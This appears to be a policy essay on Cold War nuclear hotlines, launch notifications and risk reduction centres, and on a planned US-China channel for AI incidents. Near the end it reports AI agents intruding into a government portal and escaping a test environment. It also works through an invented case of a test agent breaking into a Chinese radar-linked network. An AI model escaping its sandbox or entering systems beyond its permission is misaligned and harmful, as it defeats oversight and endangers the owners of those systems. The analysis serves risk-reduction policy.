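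Nuclear command illustrates Perry World House's reply that armed forces are slow to adopt AI. AI Frontiers describes the American system as a multibillion-dollar architecture that goes back three generations, and changing it takes years of work and testing. Suppose a new model appears every six months and a military certifies new warning software every five years. Ten models will appear between certifications, but the rule has to deal only with the one the military installs.

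The reply is weaker for the conventional planning tools and surveillance systems that worry Shanahan, since an intelligence analyst might use all ten of those models. Slow-moving limits can therefore work for launch and warning systems, but not for the information that reaches them.

Wording can also reduce the problem. A rule that two independent sensors must confirm an attack applies to any software, but a rule that names a type of model or a set of tests will need regular revision. New START had a joint commission that could adjust technical procedures without reopening the treaty, and an agreement on AI could use a similar body to update its tests. A faster procedure won't help if the parties disagree about what to change, and a state that gains an advantage from new software may prefer to keep the old rules.

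## Would hotlines, notifications and visits reduce the danger?

Hotlines, advance notices and visits let a state tell a rival what it is doing, or ask what the rival is doing, before either acts on a guess. They don't limit the software a state may run, so they avoid most of the problems of inspecting code. War on the Rocks (2026) describes the new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents as a confidence-building measure of this kind rather than arms control, because it has no means of enforcement or verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on five such measures between 1963 and 1988, and their record is the best available guide to what an AI channel could do.

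### The hotline of 1963

A hotline is a fast link between heads of state for use when an accident or a misunderstanding might start a war. The idea was years old before anyone built one. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed better links between leaders in 1962, but the Soviet Union wouldn't separate its proposal from a plan for complete disarmament. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The governments signed the hotline agreement the following June. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

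The hotline carried written messages rather than phone calls, using a telegraph cable with a radio circuit as backup. Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Satellite links came into service in 1978 and fax machines in 1986.

During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to explain what its fleet was doing in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders could see the ships moving but had to guess why, so a short message could help. The two sides used the hotline again during the 1973 war. In October 2016 President Barack Obama sent Putin a warning over the hotline not to interfere in the US election by hacking, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. In that message, Obama was accusing Russia rather than explaining an American action.

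### Notices about accidents, ships and missiles

The 1971 accidents agreement came out of the first US-Soviet talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, where both delegations turned out to be worried about accidental war. The text, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Article 3 also requires each side to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

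Article 3 would cover an AI agent that disrupted a warning network, because it applies whether the interference comes from a person, a jammer or a program. But it relies on the victim to report the interference, and a state that suspects its rival of interfering with its radars has reason not to tell that rival how well the attempt is working.

The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement dealt with a more visible danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, and some ships had collided. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and banned mock attacks, and the two navies met regularly to review complaints. Officers could therefore settle many incidents without involving their leaders. This is an attractive model for AI agents that meet in computer networks, but those agents may not be able to tell which state the other belongs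 to, as captains usually can at sea.

As Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains, US-Soviet agreements before 1988 required notice of some long-range missile launches but not all. The 1971 agreement, for instance, applied only to launches that went beyond one country's territory toward the other. At the 1988 Moscow summit, Reagan and Gorbachev's governments signed a missile launch agreement that filled this gap. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area.

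If a single missile launches on the day and from the area given in the notice, and heads for the stated patch of ocean, a warning crew has good reason to treat it as a test. A state could use a false notice to disguise an attack, but only one of one or two missiles, and a disarming strike would need hundreds.

### The risk reduction centres of 1987

In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to receive these notices and pass them on. The centers opened in April 1988, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry.

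*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the centers to a 1983 proposal by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner. That autumn, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites gave Petrov their false alarm, and Soviet officials thought a NATO exercise might be preparation for a real strike. The agreement to create the centers still took four more years. It required Gorbachev, who met Reagan in Geneva in 1985 and agreed to let experts start work on the idea.

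The senators had wanted the centres to host discussions of nuclear strategy and help manage emergencies. The role agreed for the centres was narrower, partly because the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres aren't meant to manage crises, and the hotline remains reserved for heads of government.

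The centres' work is mostly routine, which is useful in itself. Staff test the line every two hours, day and night. Most messages follow formats the two sides agreed in advance, so an officer can send one without asking a minister. The centres exchanged over 25,000 notifications under New START alone. The American centre now also handles messages on conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents.

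### Did the Cold War measures work?

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, and Daniil Zhukov argue that the centres have reduced the danger of miscalculation, though they concede there is little public evidence of cause and effect. They rely mainly on two episodes.

On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. Russia could have read this as preparation for war. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, sent a message through the centres saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The Russians might well have worked this out anyway, since the attacks were on television everywhere and Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush, but the message took little effort and removed a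 possible source of doubt.

The other episode is the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. Norway sent notice of the launch to the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it to the Russian risk reduction centre, which is inside the defence ministry. This is plausible, though somebody at the centre would still have had to pass it to the radar crew.

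The two episodes show that a good system needs someone to answer and get the message to the right people quickly. Two cases are too few to show how much the measures lowered the yearly risk of war.

The measures have also survived bad relations fairly well. In 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the United States sent Russia 1,182 New START notifications and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty the next year, but the two countries kept notifying each other of missile launches. Other measures have been easier to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on conventional forces, according to War on the Rocks.

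None of this restrained Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine. Explaining an accident does nothing about a danger that one side is creating on purpose.

### When Beijing doesn't answer

ECFR notes that China has barely any agreements of this kind with the United States, and fewer with Russia than the United States has. The American and Chinese militaries do have a crisis line, but in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon crossing the United States.

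Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, blames the Chinese chain of command. She says junior officers can't speak for the government, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Gottemoeller and Zhukov similarly describe a government unused to routine messages without constant supervision by superiors.

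China raised another objection in a 2023 paper for the NPT's members, saying that preventing crises should come before controlling them. It also accused unnamed governments of creating crises while calling for less nuclear risk. On this view, a hotline mainly helps the United States keep operating close to China's coast.

The balloon incident is weak evidence of how China would act in a nuclear emergency. China may have refused those calls to show its anger. It might answer at once if both countries feared a missile attack, but American officers can't count on that.

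### Two missile tests in the Pacific

China has been more forthcoming about missile tests, though it has made no promises to the United States. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980. On 6 July 2026 it fired another missile into the South Pacific from a nuclear-powered submarine. The South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) calls it the first known Chinese missile test from a submarine since 1982. China told the United States and some other countries before both the 2024 and 2026 tests.

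The dispute in 2026 was about how much notice China gave. A Chinese navy spokesman said China had informed "relevant nations" in advance (Lendon, 2026, *China conducts rare submarine-launched ballistic missile test, angering Pacific neighbors*). New Zealand said the launch came two hours after the notice (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*). The US State Department complained that it had received only a few hours' warning, without key details (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*).

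Two hours' notice is enough to prevent a false alarm if it reaches the radar crew and gives the missile's launch and landing locations. It is much less useful to a ship's captain who needs to leave the area. The lack of location details may therefore matter more than the short notice.

*China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the United States wants China to commit to regular notice of all intercontinental missile and space launches, as the other P5 states have done. ECFR considers a three-way agreement with Russia one of the more feasible next steps. China already has a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it can't object to the idea in principle. It has still rejected calls for new agreements, perhaps because it can stop giving voluntary notice when it likes, whereas breaking a commitment would give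 Washington grounds for complaint.

### The channel for AI incidents

The US government proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US kept its chip export controls out of the proposal. China accepted within days, and both governments included the channel in their accounts of that week's summit.

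Neither account specifies who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи*. That leaves out some cases. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to break into an American network, Beijing might know nothing about it, but Washington would still want to ask.

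Jiang, the Fudan University scholar, has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If an AI system did something unexpected, its government could use the line to say that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or that officials were still investigating. Jiang is concerned about the same runaway exchanges between automated defences that a firebreak would stop. The European Leadership Network wants governments to test their hotlines regularly and to cover AI incidents and cyberattacks on the hotlines in their crisis procedures.

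A military hotline would reach the people who watch the warning screens sooner than a channel run by economic officials would, but it would work only if the Chinese military answered.

### Visits to nuclear sites

In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been talking informally for months about visiting each other's nuclear sites. Scripps News carried the report as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. According to CNN's sources, the Chinese side raised the idea first. The officials had discussed visits to the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the Americans were open to including test sites.

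Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, denied that China was discussing such visits with Washington, according to Vesti.ru's *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая* (2026). She may have meant that there were no formal talks, or CNN's sources may have exaggerated the importance of a passing remark. Mediafax's *Mișcare surprinzătoare între SUA și China* reports that some US officials suspect China suggested the idea to improve the mood before summits.

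Visits would help most where the two governments dispute a physical fact. The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, for example, and scientists who took instruments to the test site might learn something relevant. Other visits can show very little. In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries round a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing, according to *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* on the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The diplomats learned nothing there about China's current forces. Visits to laboratories wouldn't reveal what software runs in a warning centre. They would help with AI only indirectly, because specialists who had met would know whom to call.

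### What was working in December 2026

| Measure | United States and Russia | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Leaders' hotline, in force since 1963 | Military line, which China declined to answer in 2023 |
| Duty to report interference with warning systems | Yes, under the 1971 agreement | None |
| Notice of missile launches | Required by the 1988 agreement | Voluntary, and only hours ahead in 2026 |
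| Risk reduction centres | One in each capital | Only the American one |
| Channel for AI incidents | None announced | Agreed in September, with no public sign that it has opened |
| Visits to nuclear sites | No inspections since 2020 | Informal talks, which China denies |

The agreement on AI incidents is between the pair of states with the least practice in using such channels. The United States and Russia have a tested messaging system but have announced no plan to use it for AI.

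### An intrusion that nobody ordered

AI agents already break into systems without any government telling them to. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. The European Leadership Network has discussed an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. It cautions that this incident doesn't show that a language model could get into nuclear command. The following case is therefore invented and assumes a less secure network at the edge of the warning system.

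Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes into a Chinese maintenance network that also carries data from a warning radar. The new channel is open, and both sides answer it promptly.

| Minute | What happens | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the network | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | Chinese security software reacts by cutting the radar's connection | It has an intruder and has lost a radar | Nothing |
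| 12 | Technicians trace the intruder to rented servers in the United States | The servers are American, but anyone could have rented them | Nothing |
| 20 | Beijing asks Washington about the intrusion | Its satellites show no missile launches | There is an intrusion, but not whose |
| 25 | Washington replies that it is investigating | Washington has neither admitted nor denied it | The agencies it has asked so far deny involvement |
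| 40 | The company notices that its agent is missing and calls the government | Nothing new | Which agent it is, and which servers it uses |
| 45 | Washington explains, sends the agent's records and says it will stop the agent at minute 50 | It has a story that it can partly check | What the company has told it |
| 50 | The intrusion stops | The sender can control the agent | The agent has stopped |

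The period from minute 5 to minute 45 is the most dangerous. A missile from the United States could cross the Pacific in about half an hour, and blinding a radar is a sensible first step in a surprise attack. Beijing also doesn't know that its own software caused the loss of the radar until its technicians work that out.

For most of that time, Washington can't give a reassuring answer because it doesn't have one. An officer who immediately denied responsibility might have to retract the denial 20 minutes later. Washington would do better to send the "still under investigation" message that Jiang suggests and add something it does know, such as that it has not raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

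### What could a message prove?

The message at minute 45 would let Chinese technicians compare the agent's records with their own and see whether the times and addresses matched. When the intrusion stopped at the promised minute, they would know that the sender controlled the agent or its servers.

They would not know that nobody had ordered the intrusion, because a government that had ordered it could also send accurate records, stop the agent on time and blame a company.

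A rough calculation shows how much an explanation can reduce suspicion. Suppose Beijing at first thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. It believes an innocent government would send a detailed explanation within the hour 80% of the time, and a guilty one 40% of the time.

| What Beijing receives within the hour | Chance that Washington ordered the intrusion |
|---|---|
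| A detailed explanation | 33% |
| No explanation | 75% |
| An explanation with a step that only 10% of guilty governments would take | 11% |

The last row assumes that 80% of innocent governments would take the extra step. One such step might be to let Chinese specialists question the company's engineers, which would be awkward for a government with something to hide.

The second row shows the danger of a channel that nobody answers. Once two governments have promised to explain such incidents, one that stays silent looks guilty. If the agent were Chinese and the network American, and Chinese officers had to wait days for permission to speak, Washington might mistake a bureaucratic delay for a sign of guilt. Officers on both sides would need authority to send a first message without asking their leaders, as the staff of the risk reduction centres have for routine notices.

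Beijing has to decide within the hour whether missiles are coming, though, not who was responsible. Spying on a radar network is far more common than nuclear war, and China's own satellites are better evidence of whether missiles are coming than anything Washington could write. The most helpful message may tell Chinese officers where to look, for example by naming the bomber bases where they can see aircraft still parked.

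### Could a rival use the channel to deceive?

A state might attack a warning network, claim it was an accident and use the confusion to prepare a larger attack. It could also report small, harmless incidents for years so that other states would believe an important lie later.

A channel does make such a lie easier to deliver. But a rival can also lie through an ambassador or a press conference, and the receiving state doesn't have to lower its guard when a message arrives. It can keep monitoring its satellites, move its leaders somewhere safe and repair the radar. The danger is greatest if officers treat a message as a substitute for these precautions, which is one reason to limit messages to claims the other side can check.

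Repeated dealings also discourage lying, because once a state is caught, nobody will believe its next explanation, even if it is true. But a government that has decided on a nuclear first strike won't care about its reputation afterward. A hotline can't protect a state from such an attack, so the state's forces still need to be able to survive one.

### Would states take more risks?

A government that can explain its accidents may worry less about having them, which is a smaller version of the stability-instability paradox. It might let AI agents operate more freely near a rival's networks, or order more intrusions itself, because it expects a quick message to calm the situation if something goes wrong.

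The channel may still help, depending on how much governments change their behaviour. Suppose there are ten serious intrusions a year and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to nuclear war, so the annual risk is about 1%. A channel that halves the danger of each intrusion cuts the annual risk to 0.5%. The benefit disappears if governments respond by tolerating twice as many intrusions, and at 30 a year the risk rises to 1.5%.

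There is little evidence, and it doesn't suggest an effect this large. When Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a special footing in 2022, the United States had a hotline and a risk reduction centre it could have used to explain its actions. It still postponed a missile test and kept its own alert level unchanged. That is only one case, and American leaders had other reasons for caution.

However, China complains that talk of crisis management can excuse the behaviour that causes crises. The 1972 agreement at sea offers a practical answer, because it restrained dangerous manoeuvres as well as giving the navies a way to discuss them. A US-Chinese channel for AI incidents would be safer with a similar rule, for example that companies and armed forces must be able to find and stop any AI agent of theirs within a few minutes. In the invented case, that rule would have ended the intrusion before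 Beijing had finished tracing it.
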